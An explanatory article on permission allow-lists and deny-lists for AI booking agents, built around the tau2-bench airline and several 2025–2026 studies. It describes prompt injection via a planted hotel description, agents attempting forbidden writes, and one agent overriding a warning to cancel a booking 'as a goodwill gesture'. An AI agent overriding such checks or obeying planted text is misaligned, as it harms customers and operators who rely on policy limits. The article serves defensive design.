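# Allow-lists and deny-lists for booking and scheduling agents

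## What a booking agent can do and how a permission list checks it

An allow-list contains the only actions a program may take, while a deny-list contains forbidden actions and leaves everything else open. Administrators have used both for decades to decide which senders can reach an inbox or which programs can run on an office computer. Companies now apply them to AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out a task for somebody by operating other organisations' systems. The lists suit agents that book flights, move meetings or make medical appointments fairly well, because these agents can take only a few kinds of action, and some of those cost money or take a place that somebody else wanted.

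### From a request to a booking

The language model inside a booking agent only produces text and cannot directly access an airline's database. To act, it writes a tool call, which is a request to run a named operation with given details, such as `cancel_reservation` with a booking number. An ordinary program around the model reads the request, runs the operation on the outside system and returns the result to the model as text.

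Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing and Internalizing Complex Policy Documents for LLM Agents*, write this cycle as two short equations. At step $t$ the model receives a history $h_t$, which holds the customer's request, the company's instructions and policy, and every earlier step. It returns a piece of reasoning $r_t$ and an action $a_t$:

$$(r_t, a_t) = \mathrm{LLM}(h_t)$$

A tool function $g$ then runs the action and returns a result, $o_t = g(a_t)$, which becomes part of the history for the next step. The cycle ends when the agent has resolved the request or reached its step limit. Changing one flight can take six steps: finding the customer, opening the reservation, searching for alternatives, proposing one, waiting for the customer to agree, and submitting the change.

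The Paypers' *Travelport, Mastercard complete live agentic flight booking* describes a live sale in November 2026 in which an agent from the company Booked AI found a seat on a major international airline, booked it, paid for it and had the ticket issued, all in one conversation. The customer first approved the particular flight and fare, and the payment would have gone ahead only if the details matched that approval.

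A permission list checks the model's output between $a_t$ and $g$. That output is only a request, and nothing happens at the airline until the surrounding program runs it, so a check at that point can still stop the request.

### Reading and writing

Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *τ²-Bench*, published a test of customer-service agents in which a second AI model plays the customer. One of its settings is an invented airline with 500 customers, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. The airline's agent has fourteen tools:

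| Kind | Tools |
|---|---|
| Read (6) | `get_user_details`, `get_reservation_details`, `get_flight_status`, `list_all_airports`, `search_direct_flight`, `search_onestop_flight` |
| Write (6) | `book_reservation`, `cancel_reservation`, `update_reservation_flights`, `update_reservation_passengers`, `update_reservation_baggages`, `send_certificate` |
| Neither (2) | `calculate`, `transfer_to_human_agents` |

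Read tools look things up without changing the airline's records. Write tools change something in the outside system, for example by issuing a certificate, which is travel credit the airline gives as compensation. *When Agents Look the Same* (2026), a study of how AI models inherit one another's habits, also classifies tools by their side effects, and puts the calculator and the handover to a person in a third category. The handover doesn't change any booking, but it takes up the time of the person who answers.

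A mistaken read usually does little harm, because the agent can search again. But flight searches cost airlines money, as airline analyst Henry Harteveldt notes in CBS News' *United Airlines bans AI agents from booking flights on behalf of travelers*, and an agent that opens the wrong customer's profile has exposed private data.

A mistaken write can be hard or impossible to undo. Under the τ²-bench airline's policy, a customer can add checked bags but not remove them, cannot add insurance after booking, and cannot get a refund of the balance left on a travel certificate. Not even human staff can change the number of passengers, so they cannot correct a booking that an agent made for two when three are travelling. A wrong cancellation puts the seat back on sale, and the customer may have to buy it again at that day's price. A clinic appointment cancelled by mistake may no longer be available.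 Moving a meeting takes up the time of everyone else who had planned to attend. United Airlines cited this kind of damage when it barred customers' AI agents from booking in November 2026. Its statement to travellers, as CBS News quoted it, mentioned "unintended purchases, account changes, or use of MileagePlus miles".

### The permission check, step by step

The permission check is a program, separate from the AI model, that compares each tool call with the list before the call runs. Docker, a maker of tools for software developers, documents a typical one for the agents that its software runs. In Docker's *Permissions* a call goes through four steps, and the first match settles the matter:

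1. Deny rules. If the call matches one, the check blocks it, and the agent gets an error in place of a result.
2. Allow rules. If the call matches one, it runs at once and nobody has to confirm.
3. Ask rules. An ask rule holds an action until a person confirms it.
4. The default rule, which covers every call that no rule mentions.

Rules can match a tool by its exact name or by a pattern, so `search_*` covers both of the airline's search tools. They can also depend on the details of a call, such as an amount or a file path.

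Docker calls its default rule the safety mode and has four of them. In `strict` mode, Docker asks before every call. In `balanced` mode, it runs calls it recognises as safe, mostly read-only ones, and asks about the rest. In `restricted` mode, it runs the safe calls and refuses the rest. In `autonomous` mode, it runs every call unless another rule stops it.

The default rule determines which kind of list an operator has. Eight tool names under "allow" make an allow-list only if the default refuses every other tool. If the default permits them, the list restricts nothing. Operators can easily overlook this. In Microsoft's *Tool Access Policies*, which covers an agent for looking after cloud systems, a call that matches no rule goes ahead unless some other control intervenes. An administrator there who writes only allow rules has exempted some tools from approval and blocked none. Security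 engineers generally prefer a default that refuses.

Products order the middle of the sequence differently. Docker and Microsoft check allow rules before ask rules, while the documentation for Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, gives the order as deny, ask, allow. Suppose an airline allows every tool whose name starts with `update_` and adds an ask rule for `update_reservation_flights`. In Docker's order, the broad allow rule matches first and the flight change runs without confirmation, whereas in Anthropic's order the agent has to wait for a person. Microsoft's order lets a user who has already vetted a tool stop the prompts by adding an allow rule for one conversation. But a list copied from one product to another can lose its confirmation step with no visible error in the list.

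### Why a deny rule usually wins

All three of those products check deny rules first, mainly because more than one person writes the lists. Docker combines the user's own rules with those that came with the agent, which a stranger may have written. If an allow rule could override a deny rule, the user would have to read every incoming list to know whether a prohibition still held. When deny rules come first, a single one is enough to block an action. If an airline denies `send_certificate` for all its agents, a separate team can build a rebooking agent, and that agent still can't send certificates even if the team puts them on its own allow-list.

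*Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*, from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, gives a second reason. Cedar, a language for writing permission rules, refuses requests by default, and a "forbid" rule overrides a "permit" rule regardless of their order in the file. For example, one rule might permit refunds under $500 while another forbids refunds on orders more than 90 days old. A request for a $200 refund on a four-month-old order would then fail whichever rule the program evaluates first.

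The drawback is that a broad deny rule overrides any exceptions to it. AWS gives the example of a shop that permits refunds under $100 for gold customers but forbids refunds under $500 for gold and platinum customers. Gold customers then get no refunds at all. Anthropic says that an allow rule cannot create an exception to a deny rule, so the rule's author has to narrow the deny rule itself. Still, blocking too much is probably better than allowing too much, because customers complain when an agent refuses a refund they are due, but far fewer will report one they should not have received.

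By convention, a deny rule overrides an allow rule, but a vendor can make exceptions. Microsoft lets an administrator attach a script that approves a call despite a global deny rule, and logs each such approval.

### Why the check sits outside the model

Operators can also put the same rules in the model's instructions, and some do. Liu and colleagues report that the policy documents in real agents' prompts can already reach about 50,000 tokens, the length of a short book. In the τ²-bench airline, for example, the model reads a policy that requires it to describe every change and get an explicit yes before making it. This resembles an ask rule, but nothing blocks the change if the model fails to ask. According to the policy, the booking system does not check the rules on flight changes or cancellations.

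*Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) measured the effects of that arrangement by running a small model, gpt-4o-mini, on the airline's 50 tasks, five times each. In 78% of its failures, the final database was wrong although no tool had returned an error, so neither the agent nor an operator reading the log had any sign of a problem. The larger gpt-5.2 also repeatedly attempted forbidden writes, and a check outside the model stopped at least one call in 43 of its 250 runs. Two other papers tested unguarded agents on the same airline. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) found that 66.3% of the state-changing calls from a 26-billion-parameter model broke the written policy. In *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026), the agent made a write that its task did not call for, or got the details of one wrong, in 54 of 100 runs.

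These models are small or a generation old, and the strongest agents of late 2026 presumably do better, but the case for an outside check does not depend on the exact rate. A language model receives its instructions and its data as one stream of text, and AWS argues that it cannot reliably tell them apart. An attacker can therefore plant a sentence in a hotel's description that the model may follow as an instruction, which is called prompt injection. The permission check only compares a tool name and some details with a list, so it never has to interpret that sentence. Anthropic makes the same division in Claude Code, where the program enforces the rules, and a prompt can change what the model tries but not what the program allows.

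Several products go further and hide forbidden tools from the agent. In GitLab's *Agent tool governance*, which sets limits for agents on a platform for software developers, an administrator sets each tool to "always allow", "always ask" or "always deny". The agent cannot see tools set to "always deny", so the model does not plan around actions it cannot take.

An outside check controls only the calls that pass through it. Docker states that its own check runs on the user's side and is not a security boundary against an untrusted agent. Booking agents can also bypass a check in ordinary use by working through websites. Vayo, the travel agent of Booking Holdings, uses direct connections to suppliers where they exist and otherwise operates the booking websites, according to TTG Italia's *Booking Holdings*. A deny rule for `cancel_reservation` does not stop an agent from opening the airline's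 website and pressing the cancel button there.

### Two lists, five requests

Two short lists for the τ²-bench airline show how much the choice between an allow-list and a deny-list matters. The first permits the eight tools that write nothing and refuses everything else by default. The second forbids two tools and permits the rest.

```
allow-list:  get_user_details, get_reservation_details,
             get_flight_status, list_all_airports,
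             search_direct_flight, search_onestop_flight,
             calculate, transfer_to_human_agents

deny-list:   cancel_reservation, send_certificate
```

The table covers requests from five customers. Its third column shows the answer under the airline's written policy, and the last two show the answer from each list.

| Request | Tool call | Policy | Allow-list | Deny-list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
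| Is my flight tomorrow on time? | `get_flight_status` | permits | permits | permits |
| Book me one way from Chicago to Philadelphia; yes, that price is fine | `book_reservation` | permits | refuses | permits |
| Move my basic economy ticket to a later flight | `update_reservation_flights` | forbids | refuses | permits |
| Cancel my business-class trip next month | `cancel_reservation` | permits | refuses | refuses |
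| My flight was late and I want a voucher (regular member, economy, no insurance) | `send_certificate` | forbids | refuses | refuses |

The allow-list blocks every forbidden change, but it also blocks two customers' requests that the policy permits, a booking and a cancellation. Refusing a permitted action is called over-blocking. The agent can only answer enquiries itself, but the harm is limited because it can still call `transfer_to_human_agents` to pass both requests to staff.

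The deny-list handles the Chicago booking correctly but then lets the agent change a basic economy ticket. This is a wrongful write, a write action that ran although the policy forbids it. The list also over-blocks the business-class cancellation. Adding `update_reservation_flights` to the deny-list would prevent the wrongful write but would also block every legitimate flight change.

An allow-list or deny-list that checks only tool names can't distinguish a permitted cancellation from a forbidden one. The `cancel_reservation` call contains only the booking number, so telling them apart requires opening the reservation and reading the fare class.

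An ask rule on all six write tools would work well for the flight to Philadelphia, where the danger is that the agent has misunderstood the date or the price. Travel companies already use this kind of check. According to TTG Italia, every booking that Vayo makes needs the traveller's approval. Asking the traveller would not help with the basic economy ticket or the voucher, because the traveller asked for both and would say yes. Those two requests need confirmation from the airline's staff.

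## The argument for permitting only what is listed

Security engineers settled on denying access by default long before software agents could book flights. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder set out eight design principles for shared computers. One of them, "fail-safe defaults", is that a system should deny access unless a rule permits it. They credit the idea to E. Glaser, who suggested it in 1965.

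In their first example, an airline might allow a reservation agent, who in 1975 was a person at a terminal, to make and cancel reservations for passengers whose names he can supply. It might also allow a boarding agent to print the passenger list. The airline might withhold that list from reservation agents so that a police request for it reaches the right level of management.

Saltzer and Schroeder gave two reasons for the principle. First, the designers of a large system won't think carefully about every part of it, and a part that nobody considered is safer closed than open. Second, a mistake in a rule that grants access tends to cause a refusal, which somebody quickly notices, while a mistake in a rule that excludes people tends to leave access open, which nobody doing ordinary work has a reason to notice.

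NIST, the US standards agency, applied the same reasoning to office computers. In NIST's *Guide to Application Whitelisting*, Sedgewick, Souppaya and Scarfone (2015) contrast allow-lists for software with antivirus programs, which block known bad software and run the rest. They expect allow-lists to do much better against malicious software that nobody has seen before. NIST later turned this advice into a rule for companies that handle sensitive government information. In the second revision of its requirements, reproduced in STIG Viewer's *NIST 800-171 v2*, NIST accepted either kind of list but called the allow-list stronger. In the third, *SP 800-171r3* (2024), it accepts only a policy that blocks every program not on the list.

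For an AI agent, the argument has four premises:

1. Nobody can name all the harmful actions in advance.
2. Somebody can name all the actions that the job needs.
3. A gap in an allow-list shows up as a refused request, while a gap in a deny-list stays hidden until an agent uses it.
4. A refusal costs less than a wrong action.

If all four are true, the operator should list what the agent may do and refuse everything else. But whether they are true depends on the agent and the service. Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that their principles "serve best as warnings" and aren't absolute rules.

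### Naming the harmful actions

Saltzer and Schroeder call the prevention of all misuse a negative requirement. Proving that a system meets it requires showing that "every possible threat has been anticipated".

Nobody can show that a deny-list for an agent with a command line is complete. An operating system has a huge and growing set of commands, and whoever writes the list has never used most of them. In *One Goal, Many Commands*, Chen and Lin (2026) examined 1,709 deny-lists for command-line agents and found that 69.0% to 98.6% of them did not fully block what they were meant to block.

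The τ²-bench airline is much smaller, with fourteen tools whose names an administrator can read in a minute. Let $T$ be this fixed set of tools. An allow-list $A$ and the deny-list $D = T \setminus A$, which contains every tool not in $A$, permit the same calls. For example, permitting only the eight tools that write nothing is the same policy as denying the six that write. The two lists have different effects only when somebody has overlooked a tool or the airline adds one.

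So if the list contains only tool names, the claim that nobody can name the harmful actions is false for this airline. It is also false for the fictional booking service in *PROBE* (2026), a study of how to audit agents for compliance with company policy. That service has four tools that read and four that write (hold, book, cancel and modify).

The claim is stronger once conditions are considered, because most of the harm in a booking service depends on them. The policy may allow an agent to cancel one reservation but not another. People can name most of the harmful conditions. In *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, a model read the airline's written policy and turned it into 16 deny rules over the six write tools in a single pass. Those rules gave the right verdict in 32 of 33 hand-written test cases. Yu and colleagues wrote their reference rules by hand, 16 for the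 airline and 11 for an online shop with seven write tools. Although they worked carefully from a written policy, they added two of the shop's rules only after an audit.

Some harms don't involve a tool call, so no list of tool calls will catch them. For example, one policy in *PROBE* forbids the agent to disclose internal pricing, and an agent can break it by writing to the customer. It is one of four policies, out of 20, that need judgement to check. A program can check the other 16 by looking at the tool calls, the agent's replies and the database.

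An agent that books through websites is closer to the command-line case. It may have only a few tools, such as opening a page, clicking and typing, but the effect of a click depends on the page, so an allow-list or deny-list of tool names is almost useless. The operator has to list websites instead, and can easily write an allow-list of twenty travel sites but can't write a deny-list of every other site on the web.

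### Naming what the job needs

Allow-lists suit booking agents well. Sedgewick and colleagues advise that allow-lists are most practical on centrally managed machines that run the same programs every day, such as a public kiosk that runs only a web browser and its security software. An agent that only changes flights is about as narrow as the kiosk. It needs nine tools: the six read tools, the calculator, `update_reservation_flights` and the handover to staff.

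An operator who isn't sure what the job needs can find out from records. Sedgewick and colleagues describe two ways to draw up a list for a computer: start from the software makers' information about their own programs, or scan a freshly installed machine and record what is on it. For an agent, the operator could start from the airline's published tools, or run the agent on a sample of past requests and record which tools it calls. AWS's *Strategies for using SCPs*, which covers permissions for a whole company's cloud accounts, similarly points administrators to data on when each service was last used, so that they can cut access down to what people need. However, a short sample misses rare requests. An agent may go a month without correcting a misspelt passenger name and then need to do it.

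Developers can't easily list in advance everything a general assistant will need. *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) recommends applying the 1975 security principles to AI agents, but concludes that fixed, hand-written access policies "quickly become inadequate" because an agent's plan changes as it learns new facts. In one of its examples, a user asks for a five-day trip to Paris. The assistant may need access to flights, hotels, a calendar, email and a payment card, and next week the same user will want something else. An allow-list that covers everything this user might ask for would barely restrict the assistant.

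Zhang and colleagues propose granting permissions one task at a time. A long-lived agent keeps the user's profile and creates a temporary agent for each job, which receives only the information and privileges that job needs and then disappears. This probably makes it practical to list what an agent needs, since the needs of one trip are much easier to list than the needs of one person. But every task then requires a new list. In their design, software writes it by adjusting the data-sharing rules according to how earlier tasks turned out. This moves some of the judgement that the operator wanted to take away from the model into another learned system, so they keep a fixed set of rules at the outer boundary.

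### Who notices a gap

Saltzer and Schroeder assumed that someone would quickly notice a wrongful refusal. In 1975 this was usually the person at the terminal, who couldn't open a file and went to ask why. When an allow-list wrongly blocks a booking agent, the agent has to tell the customer what it couldn't do, the customer has to complain, and the complaint has to reach someone who can edit the list.

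Many customers won't complain but will phone the airline or book with another one. In the experiments by Yu and colleagues, a refused tool call never reached the airline's system and appeared only in the log of blocked calls. If nobody reads that log, a gap in an allow-list can stay hidden as long as a gap in a deny-list.

Hiding forbidden tools from the agent, as GitLab and AWS do, makes the problem worse. The agent never tries to call a tool it can't see, so the log shows no refusals. An operator who hides tools has to look for gaps another way, such as by counting the conversations that end with a handover to staff.

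Saltzer and Schroeder's argument covers only what an allow-list leaves out, but an allow-list can also permit too much. If somebody permits `update_*` so that the agent can change flights, the agent can also alter passengers and bags, and no customer will report the excess permission. AWS's *Unlock new possibilities* warns administrators about such patterns, which can also match operations that the company adds later.

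An allow-list still has the advantage that its mistakes are easier to find. Every refusal appears in a log, so an operator can look there for gaps in the list. A wrongful write that slips past a deny-list looks exactly like a legitimate one. The airline's tools return no error, which is why Reddy and colleagues found so many failures that gave no sign of trouble.

Logging every unlisted call that a deny-list lets through can help the operator discover damage, but it doesn't prevent it. NIST's guide calls this arrangement audit mode, in which the software runs everything and records it. Saltzer and Schroeder called the general idea compromise recording, and noted that few computer systems relied on it because it is hard to guarantee that anyone discovers the damage. Keeping the log outside the agent's reach mostly solves that problem, but the operator could still learn of a cancelled seat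 only after the airline has sold it to somebody else.

### What a refusal costs

A wrong booking usually costs more than a needless refusal. That isn't quite enough for the argument, because the two may not happen equally often. Let $p$ be the probability that an unlisted call is wrong, $W$ the cost of running a wrong call and $R$ the cost of refusing a good one. On average, refusing is cheaper than permitting when

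$$pW > (1-p)R, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p > \frac{R}{R+W}$$

If $R$ is smaller than $W$, we can conclude only that the threshold is below one half. Suppose a wrong flight change costs 300 dollars to fix and a needless refusal costs 10 dollars of staff time. Refusing is cheaper if more than about 3% of unlisted calls are wrong. The model that broke the policy in two thirds of its writes in the tests by Yu and colleagues is far above that threshold. An agent that gets 99 calls in 100 right is below it, so refusing by default would cost its operator more than it saved. The case for refusal therefore weakens as agents improve.

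It weakens less against an attacker, because an average error rate describes the agent's own mistakes, whereas someone who plants instructions in a hotel's description chooses which call to provoke. For an operator worried mainly about attacks, the relevant $p$ is the one under attack.

$R$ also varies from hour to hour. During the day, a refusal may mean a two-minute wait for a member of staff. If an airline cancels a connection at eleven at night, when nobody is on duty, refusing a rebooking can lose the traveller the last seat on a morning flight. With $R$ at 400 dollars and $W$ still at 300, refusing is cheaper only if more than 57% of unlisted calls are wrong.

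The argument for permitting only what is listed assumes that a refusal leaves things in a safe state. Massacci challenges this assumption in *Is ‘deny access’ a valid ‘fail-safe default’ principle for building security*, noting that nearly all the examples in the general part of the 1975 paper concern access to information. Someone who is refused a file has exactly what he had before, so the refusal does no harm. The assumption breaks down when software controls physical things. In the Finnish town of Lappeenranta, an attack cut a heating system's internet connection, and the heaters kept restarting until they shut the heating down. Residents had no heating for a week, until somebody disconnected the system by hand. Massacci asks what would have happened if the software had also refused manual control. The paper's other example is the Ethiopian Airlines crash of March 2019, in which the pilots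 tried to override the anti-stall software and could not.

A booking agent falls between the file and the aircraft. Refusing a change leaves the old reservation intact, which is harmless as long as that reservation is still worth something. It usually is, and in those cases Saltzer and Schroeder are right. But fares rise, seats sell and check-in closes while the customer waits, and a refused clinic appointment can delay treatment. Operators can lower $R$ by giving customers another way to get help after a refusal. An agent that always has the handover to staff on its allow-list, with somebody there to answer, satisfies the premise much more often than one that can only refuse.

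Some evidence suggests that refusals can do little harm. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) ran agents on the τ²-bench airline and shop tasks, four times per task, with and without a check that enforced deny rules. In the runs where the check blocked something, the agents completed their tasks about as well as without it and complied with the policy more often. However, this shows only the effect of refusing forbidden actions, and the premise must also hold for refusals of good ones. The simulation also leaves out the harm from delay, such as a seat selling out while the customer waits.

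Zhang and colleagues warn that people tend to switch off security measures that burden them. An operator who gets ten complaints a day about refusals may decide to permit everything, which would remove the allow-list's protection.

### Upkeep, the best reason for a deny-list

AWS recommends denying agents' actions by default, but it uses the opposite default for its customers' accounts. Companies can limit all their cloud accounts at once through what AWS calls service control policies. The default policy for a new organisation allows every action on every service, and administrators then add deny rules. One reason AWS gives is lower upkeep, since staff can use newly launched services without anyone having to edit a deny-list first.

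The work of maintaining an allow-list is a serious reason not to use one. Sedgewick and colleagues say that an organisation will need dedicated staff to maintain an allow-list for software, much as it does for antivirus programs. Any update to a permitted program can stop it from matching the list, and the check then blocks it until somebody revises the list. Most companies would rather not pay people to approve things that are nearly always harmless.

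AWS's other reasons for preferring deny rules have weakened. It says that deny rules usually take less space, which matters because the policies have a maximum size. But in May, AWS (2026) doubled that maximum to 10,240 characters and raised the number of policies that an administrator can attach at one point from five to ten, so there is now four times as much room. Deny rules were also once the only rules in these policies that could have conditions, such as a limit to certain regions, but AWS (2025) extended conditions to allow rules in September 2025.

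A deny-list doesn't always take less upkeep than an allow-list. In one AWS example, a customer wanted staff to use only Amazon's AI models. The customer's policy allowed all models and denied those of three other makers, so somebody had to update it whenever a new maker's models arrived. AWS's improved version is a single rule that denies every model except Amazon's, so it works as an allow-list even though it is written as a deny rule. The upkeep depends on which changes more often, the things people may use or the things they may not. For an airline with fourteen tools, neither changes much, and each change takes only a few minutes. Sedgewick and colleagues add that a list with higher upkeep can still be cheaper in the long run, once an organisation counts the cost of cleaning up after incidents.

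AWS explains that its account policies set the most that an account may do but grant nothing themselves, so a person or program inside the account still needs a separate rule that permits the action. Allowing everything by default at the account level is tolerable because actions inside the account are refused by default. A booking agent whose only control is a deny-list lacks that second layer, so AWS's practice is weak support for relying on a deny-list alone. For agents' tool calls, AWS sells a different service that refuses everything until a rule permits it. That service became generally available in March 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026).

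### An allow-list with deny rules inside it

Most of these arguments concern a choice that operators don't have to make. AWS advises companies that, ideally, they should combine the two: an allow-list of approved services for the whole organisation, and deny rules against particular actions within those services. Its tool-call service combines them too, through Cedar's refusing default and overriding "forbid" rules. In the test that AWS gives, a call $c$ runs when at least one rule in the set of permit rules $P$ matches it and no rule in the set of forbid rules $F$ does:

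$$\big(\exists\, p \in P : p \text{ matches } c\big) \;\wedge\; \neg\big(\exists\, f \in F : f \text{ matches } c\big)$$

The parts do different work, and a mistake in one has different consequences from a mistake in another:

| Part | What it handles | What happens if the author forgets something |
|---|---|---|
| Default refusal with permit rules | Actions that nobody considered | The check refuses a legitimate request and logs it |
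| Forbid rules | Known exceptions within permitted actions | A forbidden action runs and looks normal |

For the τ²-bench airline, a combined list might look like this:

```
default:  refuse
permit:   the eight tools that write nothing,
          book_reservation, update_reservation_flights,
          cancel_reservation
forbid:   update_reservation_flights, if the ticket is basic economy
```

This list agrees with the airline's policy on all five sample requests, which neither of the simpler lists did. The flight-status question, the one-way booking from Chicago and the business-class cancellation go through. The forbid rule stops the basic economy change. The default stops the voucher, because nobody listed `send_certificate`. (The forbid rule does need the fare class, which is in the reservation and not in the call.)

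The list still allows some cancellations that the airline's policy forbids, because it has no rule about them. The forbid rules inside an allow-list are a small deny-list, and they have the same weakness, since whoever writes them has to think of each bad case. Combining the lists means the writer only has to consider the conditions on three write tools rather than every possible action, but the writer can still miss a case.

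A policy's author can further limit what an agent may do by moving conditions into the permit rules. A rule that permits `cancel_reservation` only for business-class tickets refuses cancellations in all other classes, including cases the author didn't foresee. Some of those cancellations are legitimate, but customers can complain when they are refused. In an AWS example for an online shop, a policy permits bulk discounts for platinum customers who order at least 50 items, unless the order includes limited-edition or seasonal products. Because the customer requirements are in the permit rule, a customer of a kind the author didn't foresee gets no discount.

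Putting every condition in permit rules, with no forbid rules, is risky because permit rules add up. If one team permits cancellations for business class and another team later permits all cancellations, the first team's condition no longer has any effect. AWS warns about this in its account policies and recommends explicit deny rules in most cases, because each one holds regardless of what anyone else permits. However, a forbid rule covers only the cases it names, while a condition in a permit rule also covers unforeseen ones. An airline that can't tolerate certain cancellations should probably write the restriction in both places.

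Separate levels of permission also protect against permit rules that together allow more than intended. In AWS's account policies, an action needs permission at every level from the whole organisation down to the single account, so a lower level can narrow what a higher one allows but can't widen it. A travel company could do the same with one short allow-list for all its agents and a narrower one for each agent. *Agentao* (2026), a design for software that runs AI agents, has more layers, with fixed safety checks that come before the ordinary rules and task restrictions that hold even where a broader allow rule would permit the action.

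Forbid rules are also the quickest way to stop something. AWS's *Common policy patterns* includes a rule that switches off a faulty refund tool while the other tools keep running. If flight changes start going wrong, an airline with four agents can add one forbid rule for `update_reservation_flights` and delete it when the fault is fixed, without changing any agent's allow-list. The same page includes a forbid rule with no conditions, which matches every call and stops every agent connected to that gateway.

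## Rules about the action, its details and the state of the booking

The combined list for the τ²-bench airline had one rule that a tool name alone can't express: refuse a flight change if the ticket is basic economy. To apply it, the permission check has to open the reservation. Reddy and colleagues write a check of this kind as a function of the tool's name, the details of the call and the current contents of the database:

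$$g(\text{tool}, \text{details}, \text{state}) \to \{\text{allow}, \text{reject}\}$$

The function doesn't call a language model or change the database, so the same three inputs always give the same answer. *Agentao* uses nearly the same function but adds a third possible answer, which is to ask a person. A rule may depend on the tool alone, on the tool and the details, or on all three inputs.

### What each level misses

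A rule based only on the tool's name applies to every use of the tool, so a list that permits `cancel_reservation` also permits cancellations that the fare rules forbid. The airline's booking system won't catch the mistake, and the policy warns the agent of this twice.

A rule about details can use whatever the agent wrote into the call. The airline allows at most five passengers on a reservation, and `book_reservation` lists the passengers, so a rule can refuse a sixth without looking anything up. Compensation for a cancelled flight is $100 per passenger, so a rule can also refuse any certificate above $500. But it would allow a $500 certificate for a customer who was travelling alone and is due only $100, because the call doesn't include the number of passengers on the booking. For cancellations, a rule about details is no better than a rule about names, since the call contains only a booking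 number.

A state rule reads the current record as well. Under the airline's policy, the agent may cancel a reservation if nobody has flown any part of it and at least one of four conditions holds:

$$\text{cancel} \iff \neg\,\text{flown} \wedge \big(\text{age} \le 24\text{ h} \,\vee\, \text{airline cancelled} \,\vee\, \text{business} \,\vee\, (\text{insured} \wedge \text{covered reason})\big)$$

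Suppose a customer bought an uninsured economy ticket at six yesterday evening. At three this afternoon the booking is 21 hours old, and the agent may cancel it. At seven this evening it is 25 hours old, and the check must refuse the same call. The reservation has not changed in between, so the check needs a reliable clock as well as the booking record.

The customer's reason is harder to check because it isn't in the database. The insurance covers health and weather, and the rules in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* take the reason from the customer's messages. In one test scenario, a customer says the booking was an accident and, when that fails, says their plans changed. The insurance covers neither reason. A rule can stop the agent from using a reason the customer didn't give, but it can't check whether a customer who claims to be ill is ill.

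The customer's consent is also in the conversation, not the booking record. The airline rules in the same paper accept a yes from any earlier point in the conversation and don't tie it to a particular reservation, so a customer's yes to one change may allow another. Yu and colleagues measured a 66.3% violation rate for their unguarded agent, which falls to 36.8% under a looser reading of the confirmation clause. Their check takes its facts only from tool results and the customer's own messages, so an agent can't satisfy it by writing "the customer has confirmed".

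Even a perfect rule about the state of the booking allows a change that the policy permits but the customer didn't want. If the agent books 26 June instead of 26 May, the fare rules won't catch the mistake.

### State rules on the airline's tools

*How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* tested how much a check of this kind helps. The check applied 16 deny rules to the airline's six write tools. When the agent called one of these tools, the check read the database, and if a rule matched, it returned an error message with the reason instead of a result. The agent was Qwen3-235B, an open model, and a second copy of the model played the customer. Each of the 50 tasks ran twice with the check and twice without it.

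With the check, task success rose from 39% to 54%. The share of runs with an unneeded or mistaken write, whether or not it broke a rule, fell from 54% to 35%. The unchecked agent made 26 writes that broke one of the rules, and the checked agent made none. The check refused 33 calls in 24 runs, mostly ineligible cancellations (14), wrong compensation amounts (8) and changes to basic economy flights (6).

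In one of these tasks, the customer asked to cancel a reservation that met none of the four conditions, and the agent agreed and made the call. The check blocked the call and returned the list of conditions. The agent then went through them with the customer, explained why none applied, and passed the task. Success went up along with compliance, probably because the check blocked the call while the agent could still correct its mistake.

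The study also tried two less strict arrangements on the same tasks. In one, the agent saw which rules applied to each reservation it opened, but nothing stopped it from acting. It made four forbidden writes, one of them after being notified that the action was not permitted. In the other, the check blocked a forbidden call the first time and gave a warning, but let the call through if the agent repeated it. The agent overrode the warning eight times, usually under pressure from the customer. In one run it accepted a story about a colleague's promise and wrote that it would "proceed with the cancellation as a goodwill gesture". Success rates in these two arrangements were 52% and 49%, statistically indistinguishable from the 54% with a firm refusal, but only the firm refusal prevented all forbidden writes.

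Two other groups ran comparable tests on the same 50 tasks. Reddy and colleagues used four rules, covering cancellations, bags, the number of passengers, and writes to a record that the agent hadn't read. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* tested three commercial models using a check called FORGE, with several dozen airline rules.

| Study | Agent | Runs per condition | Success without check | Success with check |
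|---|---|---|---|---|
| *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* | Qwen3-235B | 100 | 39.0% | 54.0% |
| | Qwen3.6-35B | 200 | 73.0% | 75.5% |
| Reddy and colleagues | gpt-4o-mini | 250 | 29.6% | 42.0% |
| | gpt-5.2 | 250 | 61.2% | 71.6% |
| *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* | GPT-5.2 | 200 | 63.0% | 77.5% |
| | Claude Opus 4.5 | 200 | 78.5% | 86.0% |
| | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 200 | 82.5% | 81.0% |

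The studies used different simulated customers and different rules, so only figures in the same row can be compared. Reddy and colleagues repeated the gpt-4o-mini test with 750 new runs per condition and got almost the same gain, 12.3 points against 12.4. They did not repeat the gpt-5.2 test, and its gain could plausibly be close to zero.

A check helps only an agent that tries to do forbidden things. Qwen3.6-35B had no measurable gain, because only 7 of its 200 unchecked runs contained a write that the rules would have stopped, compared with 24 of 100 for the larger Qwen model. The three commercial models show the same pattern. FORGE blocked at least one call on 19 of the 50 tasks for GPT-5.2, 12 for Claude and 2 for Gemini, and GPT-5.2 gained the most and Gemini the least. On the tasks where FORGE blocked a call, success rose from 38.6% to 69.7%. On the others, it was 84.8% with and without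 the check.

FORGE also ran on the benchmark's online shop, which has 114 tasks. With four runs of each task per model, the two domains had 1,968 runs per condition. Average success rose only from 86.3% to 87.4% in the shop, compared with 74.7% to 81.5% for the airline, probably because many of the shop's own tools already refuse forbidden changes. Its cancellation tool, for example, returns an error if the order has already shipped. Reddy and colleagues found that their rules added little in the shop too. An operator should therefore find out what the outside service enforces before writing rules for it, although a second check adds little running time. FORGE's typical decision took less than a millisecond, and it added under 7% to the running time.

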